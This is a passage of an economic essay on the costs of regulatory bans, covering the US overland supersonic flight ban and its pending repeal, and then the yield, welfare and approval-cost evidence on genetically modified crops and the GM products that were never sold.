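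The evidence for a large loss is therefore strongest when we compare the ban with no restriction. It is much weaker when we compare the ban with a strict noise limit, because some of the value the ban appears to destroy comes from flights that people on the ground would not accept anyway.

### Repeal as a test

The United States may soon provide better evidence. The executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to take steps within 180 days to repeal the overland ban and set an interim noise standard. The FAA missed that deadline by months and published its proposal in July 2026. The ban applies until the final rule, due in mid-2027, because an agency has to propose a change and take public comment before it can amend its regulations.

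The proposed Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act would instruct the FAA to allow supersonic flight over land as long as no sonic boom reaches the ground. A later administration would find a statute harder to undo than a regulation, which should matter to investors in an aircraft that takes a decade to develop. But neither the bill nor the proposed rule would let an airliner that produces an ordinary boom cross the country at full speed.

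The FAA's proposed limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot is so low that the most practical way to meet it, at least at first, is to keep the boom from reaching the ground. Pilots can do this by flying only slightly faster than sound. Air is usually warmer near the ground than at cruising height, and sound travels faster in warm air. The shock waves therefore bend upwards as they descend, and if the aircraft is slow enough, they turn back before reaching the ground. The highest speed at which this happens is called the Mach cutoff.

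In still air on a mild day, sound travels at about 340 metres a second at ground level and 295 at cruising height. An aircraft can reach about Mach 1.15 (340 divided by 295) before people below hear a boom. An ordinary jet cruises at around Mach 0.85. Ignoring the climb and descent, the 2,120 nautical miles from New York to Los Angeles would take an ordinary jet about 4.3 hours, an aircraft at the Mach 1.15 cutoff 3.2 hours, and one at Mach 1.7 about 2.2 hours. Passengers would buy a supersonic ticket to save time, and flying at the cutoff would save them roughly half as much as flying at Mach 1.7.

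The time saved would depend on the weather, because the limit applies to speed over the ground. With a tailwind of 50 metres a second, which is strong but not rare in the jet stream, an ordinary jet would travel at about 300 metres a second. The supersonic aircraft could not exceed 340, so it would save less than half an hour on the way to New York. Flying west into the same wind, it could reach about Mach 1.3 and save over two hours. Cold weather lowers the limit. When the air at ground level is −15°C, sound travels about 5% more slowly there than on a mild day. Pilots would need good forecasts and a margin for error, which would lower the usual speed further.

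Speth and colleagues modelled a cautious version of this, with aircraft flying at Mach 1.05 over restricted areas. They found that it recovered some of the market lost to a ban and could give supersonic aircraft an advantage over ordinary jets. Drag is also unusually high close to the speed of sound, so an airline would pay more for fuel on the part of the trip where it saved the least time.

Sales under the new rule will therefore measure demand for flying somewhat faster than today's jets over the United States, a smaller market than the 440 to 470 aircraft in the MIT forecast. If sales stay low after 2027, the cause could be weak demand or the speed limit that the noise rule creates in practice. An aircraft with a shaped, softer boom might eventually escape the cutoff, but Li and colleagues note that it is hard to design one that is both quiet enough and good enough at its job.

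### What Boom's orders reveal

Boom is trying to sell an airliner, the Overture, in these conditions. United agreed in 2021 to buy 15, with options on 35 more, if the aircraft met its requirements for safety, running costs and sustainability. American Airlines paid a deposit on 20 in 2022 and took options on 40, and Japan Airlines has options on up to 20. Including options, these agreements cover up to 130 aircraft.

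The airlines made these agreements while the ban was in force, and Boom was offering the Overture for supersonic flight over water. If all 130 became firm orders, they would exceed the higher MIT figure for a market under a ban and strongly support the optimists about ocean routes. But an airline with a conditional order can wait to see whether the aircraft works before it pays the full price. Few of the airlines that reserved supersonic aircraft on easy terms in the 1960s ever flew one. In October 2026, United expressed doubts about the Overture.

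Boom has also had trouble with its engine. Rolls-Royce stopped working with the company in 2022, and Boom decided to develop its own engine, Symphony. In January 2025 Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, flew faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, which showed that flight below the cutoff is practical. But the XB-1 used existing engines, which the Overture cannot do.

In December 2025 Boom announced that it would sell a gas turbine based on its Symphony engine to generate electricity for data centres. Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI, ordered 29. Boom presented the turbines as a way to pay for the airliner and gain experience with the engine. The plan may work, since the turbine and the engine share important parts. The order also shows that customers will commit money to Boom's engine technology more readily for generating power than for flight.

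This evidence doesn't establish how many people would buy tickets. Conditional orders show that airlines want the chance to own the aircraft if it succeeds, and Boom's turn to turbines shows that it needs income long before it can deliver an aircraft. Investors may be hesitating over passenger demand, but they could equally be worried about the engine, certification or the final form of the noise rule. Firm orders with large nonrefundable deposits would be much better evidence of demand, especially if airlines placed them after the new rule and named overland routes.

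Boom had never delivered an airliner when the president signed the order, so it was not campaigning for repeal to protect existing revenue. Investors had funded its work in the hope of future sales. The small model of feedback left out investors who pay for such a campaign themselves. They seem to have helped here, though an administration already keen to deregulate made the task easier, and it took more than fifty years for such a company and such an administration to exist at the same time.

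## What GM crops earn where they are allowed and what bans cost

Economists can compare decades of results from places that allow GM crops and places that ban them, which they can't do for supersonic airliners. They still have to separate the effect of the seed from other changes that raise yields, such as better machinery, more fertilizer and ordinary plant breeding.

### Comparing crops, countries and years

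*National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2023) uses a triple-differences design, which compares yields across years, crops and countries at once. The invented figures below illustrate the method with one country that approves GM maize and one that bans it. Neither grows GM rice.

| | Yield before (tonnes per hectare) | Yield after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
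| Approving country, maize | 4.0 | 5.6 | 40% |
| Approving country, rice | 4.0 | 4.8 | 20% |
| Banning country, maize | 4.0 | 4.6 | 15% |
| Banning country, rice | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10% |

Maize yields in the approving country rise by 40%. Rice yields there rise by 20%, so good weather, subsidies and general progress in farming could account for half of maize's gain. Some of the other 20 percentage points might come from ordinary maize breeding, which helps farmers everywhere. In the country with the ban, maize yields rise by only 5 points more than rice yields. Subtracting those 5 points from the 20 gives an estimated effect of 15 points from approving GM maize.

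The real study makes the same subtractions for 60 field crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. Four of the crops have GM varieties on the market: cotton, maize, soybeans and rapeseed (canola). Countries approved these varieties in different years, and Hansen and Wingender count from the first year in which farmers could freely harvest a GM crop, regardless of the law. For example, they treat Honduras as having a ban because it allows GM maize only in parts of three of its 18 regions.

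In countries that approved GM crops, yields of the four crops relative to other crops had followed the same trend before approval as in countries with bans. Ten years after the first unrestricted harvest, farmers were planting GM seed on about 80% of the crop's area, and yields were about 40% higher than they would otherwise have been.

The two economists do not attribute the growth in area under these crops to GM seed, because that area was already growing faster than the area under other crops before approval, and soybeans account for the later growth. A soybean industry that is already expanding has the motive and the money to press for approval, so in some countries the crop's value may have helped to end the restriction.

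The benefit of the usual GM traits, surviving a weedkiller and resisting insects, depends on how much farmers were losing to weeds and insects, because neither trait makes a healthy plant in a weed-free field yield more. Poor farmers in warm countries usually lose the most. The first two columns of figures below show the study's annual estimates converted into gains after ten years.

| Crop | Yield gain, country like India | Yield gain, country like the United States | Fall in 2019 world output without GM seed | Rise in 2019 world output without bans |
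|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | about 86% | about 20% | 33% | 13% |
| Maize | 64% | no clear effect | 7% | 28% |
| Rapeseed | about 62% | no clear effect | 2% | 26% |
| Soybeans | about 43% | no clear effect | 5% | 4% |

GM seed added about $39 billion to the value of the world's crops in 2019. To grow as much without it, farmers would have needed 3.4% more cropland, an area about the size of Spain. If every government with a ban had lifted it ten years earlier, output would have been worth $69 billion more. The bans therefore limited the gain to roughly a third of what existing varieties could have produced. That figure excludes varieties that developers abandoned or never began because of the restrictions.

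### Whether banned fields would respond in the same way

The $69 billion estimate for countries that do not grow GM crops is based on countries that do. It would be too high if governments had approved GM seed mainly where pests were worst, because the other countries would then have less to gain.

Hansen and Wingender's online appendix compares the two groups of countries on 13 characteristics from before or around the time GM crops arrived, including temperature, rainfall, frost, soil, pesticide use and income per head. None of the differences is statistically significant, and average temperatures differ by less than a third of a degree. But only 29 countries approve commercial planting, and with so few, a test can miss a large difference. For example, value added per farm worker was nearly twice as high in one group as in the other, but the difference is not statistically significant.

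The comparison over time removes the effect of permanent differences, such as Brazil having more insects than Norway, or better soil for maize than for wheat. The design also removes anything that affects all of a country's crops in a particular year. But if a government approved GM maize and subsidized maize fertilizer in the same year, the estimate would still be biased, because the subsidy would help only maize.

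Hansen and Wingender argue that most of the bans are explained by the public mood when governments first considered GM crops. The crops reached Europe during the mad cow disease scandal, when trust in food regulators was low. In Latin America, Bolivia and Colombia let companies carry out risk assessments and field trials at the same time, and approved GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required companies to do one after the other, and by the time they had finished, the opposition was strong enough to stop them. If this difference in procedure led to Peru's ban, the ban is not evidence that the crops were worth less there.

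The economists also repeated the analysis with several other statistical methods, with 1996 as the starting date for every adopter, and without sub-Saharan Africa or countries with long frosts. The average effect on yields persisted, although some of the alternative dates made the estimate less precise.

These checks support the average better than they support the figures for particular crops in poor countries. The cotton figure is well supported because India, China, Pakistan and several other fairly poor countries have grown GM cotton for years. The rapeseed figure is poorly supported because farmers grow GM rapeseed commercially only in Canada, the United States and Australia. The 62% gain for a country like India therefore assumes that income and frost alter the effect in the same way for all four crops.

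Maize lies somewhere in between. The gain in maize yields disappears in the appendix graph that excludes countries with less than ten years of GM harvests, which, going by approval dates, are Paraguay, Colombia and Vietnam. The economists point out that all the excluded countries are relatively poor and had large gains, as their explanation predicts. Still, three countries with a few harvests each are a weak basis for estimating what maize farmers lose across Africa and Asia. The evidence is best for cotton, but bans on GM cotton now do relatively little damage. The estimated damage is greatest for maize and rapeseed, where the evidence is weakest.

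### Studies that find smaller gains

A 2020 study by Scheitrum, Schaefer and Nes also compared adopting countries with the rest, but found no significant effect on yields. Hansen and Wingender think this is partly because the study misclassified some countries. They say it counted countries as adopters if they had approved a GM crop but still prevented farmers from growing it, and counted some countries as non-adopters although farmers there grew GM crops without formal approval. The explanation is plausible, since both errors would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

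In their review, *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate*, Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues (2026) describe the results for soybeans as mixed. One study of American counties found that GM seed raised maize yields but not soybean yields. The reviewers also warn that early gains can shrink as insects and weeds adapt. In countries that have grown GM crops since the 1990s, yields were slightly higher after 20 years than after ten, so adaptation had not eliminated the advantage by 2019. However, farmers may have been paying more to keep it.

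The conversion of yields into money matters more for the cost of bans. The $69 billion is the value of the extra crops at existing prices. If the world grew 28% more maize, the price would fall. Consumers would benefit, but farmers would earn less for each tonne. The estimate also leaves out the higher price of GM seed, which would lower it, and savings on pesticides and labour, which would raise it. Those savings are the main reason Americans plant GM maize and soybeans.

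Economists use general equilibrium models, in which prices, wages and trade all adjust together, to allow for such effects. Mahaffey, Taheripour and Tyner (2016), in *Evaluating the Economic and Environmental Impacts of a Global GMO Ban*, estimated that losing all GM crops would reduce the world's economic welfare by up to $9.75 billion and raise food prices by 0.27% to 2.2%, depending on the region. The $9.75 billion is about a quarter of the $39 billion in output that Hansen and Wingender attribute to the same crops. The two studies cover different years and assume different yield effects, so the ratio is only a rough guide. If the same ratio held for the bans, the $69 billion in lost output would mean a welfare loss of about $17 billion a year.

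A newer model, in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025), should eventually give a better answer. It represents bans on cultivation and bans on imports separately. In the model, a cultivation ban stops a country from producing GM seed or buying it abroad, and an import ban makes the cost of bringing in the harvested crop infinite.

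The results so far are preliminary and cover only the effects of GM technology. The effects of actual bans are listed as future work. In the model, GM seed raises the potential maize yield in low-income countries by 53% to 67%, depending on how much fertilizer and machinery farmers use, but farm wages in those countries rise by only 0.01%. In Brazil, farm wages fall by 2.6%. These figures could change a good deal because the model leaves out animal feed, a major use of maize and soybeans. Still, they suggest that a large yield gain doesn't necessarily bring an equally large gain for the people growing the crop.

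### Who collects the gains

The best-known estimates of how much GM crops have added to farm income come from Graham Brookes of the consultancy PG Economics, who has updated them regularly since 2005. *Farm income and production impacts from the use of genetically modified (GM) crop technology* (Brookes, 2022), which many people still quote, put farmers' extra income between 1996 and 2020 at $261.3 billion. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026) raises the total to $384.9 billion through 2024, including $29 billion in that year. American farmers received $165 billion, South American farmers $118 billion, and cotton growers in China and India $66.5 billion.

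Brookes multiplies the gain per hectare in published studies by the area planted, then subtracts the extra cost of the seed. Where a year has no study, he applies a result from another year. Some of his data come from Monsanto, which developed many of the crops and had an interest in high figures. These data include the company's unpublished farm surveys and a report that its Brazilian branch commissioned. On land use, at least, his estimate is still more cautious than Hansen and Wingender's. He calculates that without GM seed, farmers would have needed 25.5 million extra hectares to match their 2024 output, compared with 48 million for 2019 in Hansen and Wingender's study.

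Brookes's figures also help estimate capturable value, because they divide the gains between farmers and the businesses that supply seed. He puts the suppliers' share at 24% of the total. Another of his figures, that farmers gained $4.17 for each extra dollar they spent on GM seed, implies a share closer to a fifth. These shares mean suppliers took in roughly $90 billion to $120 billion over 29 years, or $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The companies that developed the traits shared that money with plant breeders, seed multipliers, distributors and shops.

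If suppliers could collect a fifth of the $69 billion that bans cost, they would earn about $14 billion a year from ending every ban. But dozens of governments maintain their own bans, so a company has to lobby each one separately, and repeal in one country gains it only that country's seed sales. In poor countries, where the yield gains are largest, suppliers keep a smaller share of the benefit because patents and seed rights are harder to enforce.

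### Europe's modest loss

The European Union stopped approving most GM crops in late 1998. According to Jackson and Anderson, economists at the University of Adelaide, this unofficial moratorium ended in April 2004, but strict labelling rules and slow approvals then had much the same effect.

European farmers probably gave up fairly little per hectare. Much of the European Union is cool and rich, like the parts of North America where GM maize, soybeans and rapeseed bring no clear increase in yield. The remaining benefit is cheaper or easier control of weeds and insects. By Brookes's figures, weedkiller-tolerant maize saves American farmers nearly $33 a hectare, and tolerant rapeseed earns North American and Australian growers $46 to $64 a hectare more than ordinary rapeseed. Romanian farmers grew GM soybeans from 1999 until 2006, just before the country joined the Union, and earned about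 $45 a hectare more than they would have with ordinary seed.

If GM crops earned European farmers an extra $50 a hectare, planting 10 million hectares would bring in $500 million a year. But a farmer with 100 hectares would gain only $5,000, and would have to fight public opinion and retailers to get it. Livestock farmers, who might have been strong allies, could already import GM feed. The low-value explanation fits here, at least for why the pressure for repeal stayed weak.

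Yield gains do not explain why GM crops spread widely in America but remained restricted in Europe. American farmers gain no more in yield than European farmers would, yet they plant GM varieties on over 85% of the land under each of the four main crops. Hansen and Wingender see no reason why the crops should be less profitable in Europe than in North America, and note that European farmers and biotech companies were just as eager to use them. If the potential value was similar in both places, something besides value decided the outcome.

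Timing may well explain why the United States and Europe diverged on GM crops. American farmers began planting them in 1996, so within a few years a large industry stood to lose from any ban. In Europe, opposition grew while applications for approval were still pending. The small feedback model produces the same pattern when one country restricts a technology before an industry exists and another does not.

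Spain is a partial exception. It grows some insect-resistant maize, but GM seed covers less than a third of its maize area, well below the level in most countries that allow it freely. Hansen and Wingender blame European regulation. Some Spanish farmers may also have too few of the insects to justify the price of the seed, in which case it would be worth little to them even without the regulation.

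### Africa's larger loss

The low-value explanation fits sub-Saharan Africa much less well. Hansen and Wingender estimate that bans hurt this region more than any other. It is warm and relatively poor, and its farmers grow a lot of maize and cotton. Farming also makes up a large part of its economies, so the same percentage loss in crops does more harm than in Europe. Yet in 2019, more than 20 years after GM seed became available, most African governments did not allow it.

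The size of the loss is uncertain. South Africa is the only country in the region where the study records unrestricted commercial harvests of GM maize, and it is much richer than most of its neighbours. The estimates for the rest of the continent rely on the link between income and yield gains elsewhere, and African farmers who lack fertilizer or credit might gain less than estimated. But the estimates would have to be far too high for the potential gains to be as small as Europe's relative to the size of the economy.

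Some countries may ban GM crops to protect their exports to Europe. According to earlier research that Hansen and Wingender cite, many African countries ban them out of concern for their agricultural exports there. Mexico allowed commercial planting of GM soybeans in 2012 but quickly withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing sales in the European Union.

If African governments held back GM crops mainly because of export worries, they should have been readier to approve cotton than food crops, since nobody eats the fibre and growers can export it freely. The approval dates in Hansen and Wingender's appendix fit this fairly well. By 2019 seven African countries had approved GM cotton at some point (South Africa, Burkina Faso, Sudan, Eswatini, Ethiopia, Malawi and Nigeria), but only South Africa had approved GM maize.

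The same pattern would appear if Africans themselves worried about eating GM food, so it does not prove that European buyers were responsible. Exports also cannot explain why most of the cotton approvals took so long. Five of the seven came in 2012 or later, and Burkina Faso dropped GM cotton in 2016.

Restricting GM crops to protect exports may also have lost countries more than it gained them. Anderson (2010), in *Economic Impacts of Policies Affecting Crop Biotechnology and Trade*, found that if sub-Saharan African countries banned GM imports, the gain in market access would be small compared with the losses. That finding concerns import bans, and a ban on planting has different costs. An AAEA press release, *Global food trade and the costs of nonadoption of genetic engineering*, describes research that put food prices 6% higher in countries that had not adopted the technology, a serious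 burden for poor countries that import much of their food.

A policy can survive such losses if the people who benefit from it are better organized than the people it hurts. A few exporters know which European customers they might lose, while millions of small farmers would each gain only a modest amount and may never have seen the seed that would have raised their harvest. This is an inference from the economics, since none of these studies measured lobbying in African capitals.

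The evidence that European donors influenced the bans is weaker. Hansen and Wingender describe campaigns against GM crops around the world by activists and charities, notably British ones. Foreign campaigners could well have influenced policy in countries with few specialists of their own. But the study gives no evidence that African governments imposed bans to keep European aid. Testing that would require comparing aid budgets with the dates of the decisions.

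To the extent that European demand explains the African bans, Europe's restrictions have also lowered the technology's value in Africa. A rule that costs a French farmer a few dozen dollars a hectare could make GM maize too risky for an exporting African country to approve. GM seed would then earn little there because of the European market, so its low earnings would not show that it was unsuited to African farms.

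Africa is therefore evidence against the claim that bans last only where a technology is worth little. It is a less decisive test of the demand-pull prediction, because most of the gain would go to small farmers with little political power and to people buying food, and seed companies could collect only part of it.

### Bans that gave way

Some bans did collapse, and farmers often began planting before the law changed. Brazilian and Paraguayan farmers brought in GM soybean seed from Argentina, which had approved it in 1996. Hansen and Wingender report that the farmers did this for years without government interference before their own countries legalized its sale. Pakistani farmers obtained insect-resistant cotton seed from India, which had approved it in 2002. They were openly harvesting the cotton by 2003, seven years before Pakistan formally approved it.

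This is good evidence that the farmers wanted the seed, because nobody was promoting it through legal sales. It is weaker evidence of how much they valued the seed, since they ran little risk of punishment. Brazil's later record is more informative, because by 2019 the country had nearly 28% of the world's GM crop area, second only to the United States, according to figures in Barbosa and colleagues' trade model.

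In all three countries, the crop's value to farmers seems to have helped end the restriction, consistent with the demand-pull prediction. Once they depended on the seed, enforcing a ban would have meant destroying harvests or ruining farmers who could vote. But ending the restriction this way also required a neighbour that already allowed the crop, and seed that farmers could carry home and multiply. Farmers can save soybeans from one harvest and plant them the next year, whereas hybrid maize loses much of its vigour when replanted this way. Kenyan and Zambian maize farmers in the early 2000s were worse placed on both counts than Brazilian soybean farmers near the Argentine border.

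China loosened its restrictions in a more orderly way. It imported no soybeans in 1995, but later bought about a third of the world's crop, much of it from countries that grow GM varieties, while its own production stagnated. Ma explains in *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?* that the government allowed pilot planting of GM soybeans in 2021 and has allowed controlled planting nationwide since 2024. Qin and Merel (2026) connect the expansion of GM maize and soybeans to a national strategy for food security. High value may well have helped to end this ban too, but the most important beneficiary was a government worried about relying on foreign suppliers, and it acted 25 years after American farmers began planting GM soybeans.

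India still has not approved cotton that tolerates glyphosate, even though unauthorised planting appears to be widespread, as it was in Pakistan before 2010.

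## GM crops that were never developed or never sold

The $69 billion estimate of what bans cost leaves out any seeds that companies didn't develop because of restrictions. That could matter, because very few kinds of GM products are on the market.

*Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have widely commercialized only two traits, tolerance of weedkillers and resistance to certain insects. By 2019 farmers could legally plant 14 GM crops somewhere in the world, but the four main ones took up nearly 99% of the area planted with GM crops. Laboratories have also produced plants that resist fungi and bacteria, withstand drought and heat, or use nitrogen more efficiently, but regulators have approved few of these for sale.

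The range of products would be just as narrow if the first two traits had simply been the best ideas. Weeds and caterpillars trouble farmers almost everywhere, so the market for seeds that deal with them is enormous. To tell the two explanations apart, we have to look at why the other products failed.

### Research on quality traits

Quality traits affect the harvested crop itself, including its nutrients, how fast it ripens and how well it suits processing. In 2009 the agricultural economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman and the plant scientist Alan Bennett published a history of 558 such innovations. Many breakthroughs in flower colour and fruit ripening came in the 1980s, when the field was new, according to UC Davis' announcement of the results, *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*. Research on quality traits levelled off around 1998 and then declined, although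 people in the industry had expected it to grow in the 1990s as products reached the shops.

Zilberman thought the drop was most closely linked to Europe's 1998 halt in approvals and its effect on regulators in other countries. Those regulators were mainly worried about pest-control crops. If he is right, the quality traits were held back by a dispute about other products.

The timing fits his explanation. A company planning a 2010 product launch had good reason to stop work in 1998 if it no longer expected to sell in Europe, just as drug companies respond to markets many years ahead. But this is a single decline, and other things changed in the same years. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group, paid for part of the study.

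The best-known quality trait had already failed commercially. In 1994, with American regulators' approval, the Californian company Calgene began selling the Flavr Savr, a GM tomato that softened slowly. Many shoppers were willing to pay extra for it, but the plants yielded poorly and ripe tomatoes were expensive to pick and ship. Calgene lost money, and the tomato was gone from the shops by 1997, a year before Europe stopped approving GM crops. Investors could reasonably have concluded that quality traits were a bad business whatever European regulators did.

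Many of the missing traits were also harder to engineer. A single added gene can make a plant tolerate a weedkiller or poison a caterpillar. Drought tolerance and nutrient content usually depend on many genes, and changing them can reduce yield. A trait that works in a greenhouse may be of no use in a field, so the number of laboratory successes overstates the number of products that restrictions could have blocked.

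Gene editing offers a partial test, because some countries regulate it lightly. It alters a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2019 the American company Calyxt began selling oil from gene-edited soybeans with a healthier mix of fats, and US regulators did not treat the soybeans as GM crops. The business still did poorly, and Calyxt soon gave up selling soybean products. One failure proves little, especially for a small company competing with cheap ordinary oil, but it does show that a crop edited for better quality can do poorly commercially even when approval is not a heavy burden.

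Graff and his colleagues also surveyed 49 quality innovations that developers expected to complete by 2015. In 2019, the same two traits still dominated the world's GM area. Either approval was too expensive for the new products or the developers had been too hopeful, and probably both were true of some. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* emphasizes the expense. It argues that most people underestimate how far regulation has held back traits aimed at consumers, because developers rarely submit a crop for approval unless it promises a high return.

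### What approval costs

The most widely used cost estimates come from surveys of the largest seed companies. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) reports that bringing a new trait to market cost an average of $136 million and took 13.1 years. AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) reports that the cost had since fallen by $21 million, but the time had grown to 16.5 years. The regulatory phase accounted for 37.6% of the cost and 51.1% of the time. Both surveys covered only large commodity crops approved for planting in two countries and for import in at least five.

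Other estimates are far lower. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) collected more than 70 figures for 16 countries. The direct cost of compliance ranged from $73,000 for one product in one market to $35 million for the full set of approvals that a major crop needs. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each study counts. Some economists include only tests and paperwork, while companies may also count some of their earlier research as a cost of regulation. Companies keep their detailed figures secret, so outsiders cannot easily check the higher estimates.

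Beghin, This and Jones (2024), in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*, used the survey of 2022 to calculate how much a trait must earn to repay its cost. They compared a gene-edited crop under GM rules with the same crop under the rules for ordinary plant breeding. Their calculation adds up costs and revenues over 30 years, reducing later sums by 4% for each year of waiting:

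present value = sum over years t of (P × B − C) / 1.04^t

C is the cost in a given year. B is what the trait would bring in each year if every grower used it, and P is the share of growers who use it, which rises to a maximum of one half. The trait breaks even when the present value is zero.

B has to be $31.06 million a year under GM rules, 2.76 times the $11.26 million needed under ordinary rules. Higher costs explain only part of the difference, since the present value of costs is 1.66 times as high under GM rules ($85.85 million, compared with $51.70 million). Later and slower sales multiply the required revenue by about 1.66 again. Delay therefore matters as much as spending in this calculation, though the 30-year limit exaggerates its effect by leaving fewer years of sales after a late launch.

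Only part of the saving comes from lighter rules. Beghin and colleagues also assume that precise editing would halve the time and cost of breeding the trait into commercial varieties and testing them, and they apply this assumption only to the case under ordinary regulation. When they repeated the calculation with much lower costs from a survey of experts, the break-even revenue fell to $3.41 million under GM rules and $1.37 million under ordinary ones.

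Dividing these revenues by a crop's area gives the annual fee a company would have to collect per hectare planted with its trait if half the growers adopt it.

| Area of the crop | GM rules, company costs | Ordinary rules, company costs | GM rules, expert estimate | Ordinary rules, expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million hectares | $3.11 | $1.13 | $0.34 | $0.14 |
| 1 million hectares | $31 | $11 | $3.41 | $1.37 |
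| 100,000 hectares | $311 | $113 | $34 | $14 |
| 1,000 hectares | $31,060 | $11,260 | $3,410 | $1,370 |

Phillips and Williams use $10 a hectare as an example of what a company might clear on GM maize. With a fee of $10 and the companies' own costs, a crop would need about 3.1 million hectares to repay a new trait under GM rules and 1.1 million under ordinary ones. Maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat easily exceed both areas. A crop of 500,000 hectares is too small under either set of rules, so its low value would deter a company even without the GM rules. The GM rules change the outcome only for crops between 1.1 and 3.1 million hectares.

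These limits are lower for crops that sell for more. American farmers grow roughly 400,000 hectares of potatoes, so a new potato trait would need a fee of $78 a hectare under GM rules. Potatoes sell for thousands of dollars a hectare, and a grower who could stop spraying might well pay that. Hawaii's growers have only about a thousand hectares of papaya, so virus-resistant papaya could never have repaid a company at these costs. Public researchers developed it in the 1990s, before the costs rose so high. Noack and colleagues estimate that regulation costs more than $40 million per new trait, which is more than most public institutes and smaller firms can afford today.

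Seed sales in a small country, like those of a small crop, may not repay the cost of approval. Phillips and Williams cite estimates that approving the first GM version of a crop in a developing country costs $500,000 to $5 million and takes two to seven years. If approval costs $500,000 and takes five years, a company earning $10 a hectare would have to sell seed for an average of 10,000 hectares a year for the next five years to recover that money within ten years of applying. This leaves out the cost of adapting the seed to local conditions. Phillips and Williams calculate that in at least 40 maize-growing countries, sales would probably not repay even the lowest approval cost within ten years.

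In such countries, companies usually don't apply for approval. According to Phillips and Williams, regulators have rejected few, if any, GM products outright for health or environmental safety reasons. What looks like a ban is often a lack of applications. Each market is worth little on its own, but the markets are separate partly because of regulation. If ten small countries accepted one another's safety reviews, a company could use a single approval to sell to farms in all of them.

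The high cost of approval may also have weakened the lobby for repeal, by giving the companies that can afford it a reason to accept the restriction. Those companies face less competition from firms that can't afford approval. Phillips and Williams report that firms treat their skill at getting through the process as a trade secret, because disclosing it could help competitors. The largest seed companies would gain from faster approvals, but they might lose something if approval became cheap for everyone.

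#### Grapes

Approval costs do not explain every missing crop. For a gene-edited wine grape in France, Beghin and colleagues estimate a break-even revenue of $1.72 million a year under GM rules and $0.64 million under ordinary ones. France has several hundred thousand hectares of vines, so a few dollars a hectare could cover either figure if enough growers wanted the plant. But a new grape variety would take 19 years even under ordinary rules, which deters private companies and leaves most of the work to public institutes.

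Those institutes have largely avoided GM grapes in Europe because so many growers and other interested groups dislike them. Researchers in the United States, Canada and Chile recorded 60 GM grape projects between 1995 and 2010. In 2010, protesters in Colmar, France, destroyed a field trial that had taken five years of work and about €1 million. Beghin and colleagues therefore add the cost of guarding fields and greenhouses to their estimate. In *Toward two decades of plant biotech*, Halford (2012) blames European regulation for nearly halting GM crop development there. The case of GM grapes suggests that hostility would have driven away some of the research even under lighter rules.

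### The potato and the wheat that buyers refused

In 1995, Monsanto launched NewLeaf in the United States, a potato containing a bacterial protein that kills the Colorado potato beetle. By then, the beetle had become resistant to every available insecticide in some regions, according to *Modern Techniques in Colorado Potato Beetle (Leptinotarsa decemlineata Say) Control and Resistance*. Growers who planted NewLeaf sprayed much less and saved money.

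Monsanto's NewLeaf potato was legal in the United States for as long as it was sold. But around 1999 and 2000, large buyers such as McDonald's and the french fry maker McCain rejected GM potatoes, and Monsanto stopped selling NewLeaf in 2001. A few companies buy a large part of the American potato crop, so a grower who loses one of them may have nowhere else to sell. The buyers had little reason to risk bad publicity, since the savings on insecticide went to growers.

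NewLeaf also had commercial weaknesses. Growers had to plant ordinary potatoes beside it to slow the spread of beetles that could survive the protein, which many were not used to doing. In the same year that NewLeaf appeared, growers got a new class of insecticides, the neonicotinoids, which killed the resistant beetles. The GM potato was then worth only its advantage over an effective spray. McDonald's refusal ended sales, but NewLeaf might have remained a minor product even if the company had accepted it.

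Monsanto never sold its herbicide-tolerant wheat. Uncontrolled weeds can reduce wheat yields by more than 20%, so the trait had an obvious use. Barbosa and colleagues attribute the failure to concern about export markets. The United States and Canada export much of their wheat, and importers in Europe and Japan had made clear that they did not want a GM variety. Monsanto shelved the project in 2004. In its announcement, the company also noted that the area of spring wheat in the United States and Canada had fallen by nearly a quarter since 1997, so the potential market was shrinking for unrelated reasons.

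Foreign buyers can make a useful seed unprofitable for the country that grows it, as an invented example shows. Suppose wheat brings in $600 a hectare, and a GM seed planted on a quarter of the land saves $20 a hectare in weed control, or $5 averaged over all the land. Half the harvest is exported, and importers pay 3% less for every shipment because they cannot be sure that any is free of GM grain. That costs growers an average of $9 a hectare. Farmers who use the seed still gain $11 a hectare, but those who don't lose $9 and growers as a group lose $4, so their associations have good reason to ask the seed company to stop selling it.

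Keeping the two kinds of grain apart would avoid the loss, but separate silos, trucks and tests cost money, and an importer may still refuse a cargo over a small accidental mixture. Each importing country also makes its own approval decisions, so a farmer may legally plant a seed that a customer's government has not approved. Phillips and Williams report that developers had proposed 144 GM products by 2011, and that no country had reviewed and approved them all. In 19 countries that had approved at least one, regulators had on average completed food-safety reviews for 27% of the possible cases and environmental reviews for 12%.

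GM soybeans faced the same obstacle but were sold anyway. Most soybeans become animal feed or oil, so shoppers seldom see them as a recognizable food, while wheat goes into bread. Soybean buyers also had fewer alternatives. Phillips and Williams cite an estimate by Brookes that countries growing GM crops account for about 95% of the world's soybean trade. An importer who insisted on ordinary soybeans would have had to pay more for a scarce product. Wheat importers could buy from many countries, none of which grew a GM variety, so refusing American GM wheat would have cost them very little. The first country to adopt GM wheat would have carried the whole risk, which may be why none did for so long.

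### Did restrictions create the reluctance?

In both cases, companies acted on what they expected shoppers to do. Their decisions don't show whether shoppers would have refused the products, or whether shoppers disliked GM food before governments restricted it.

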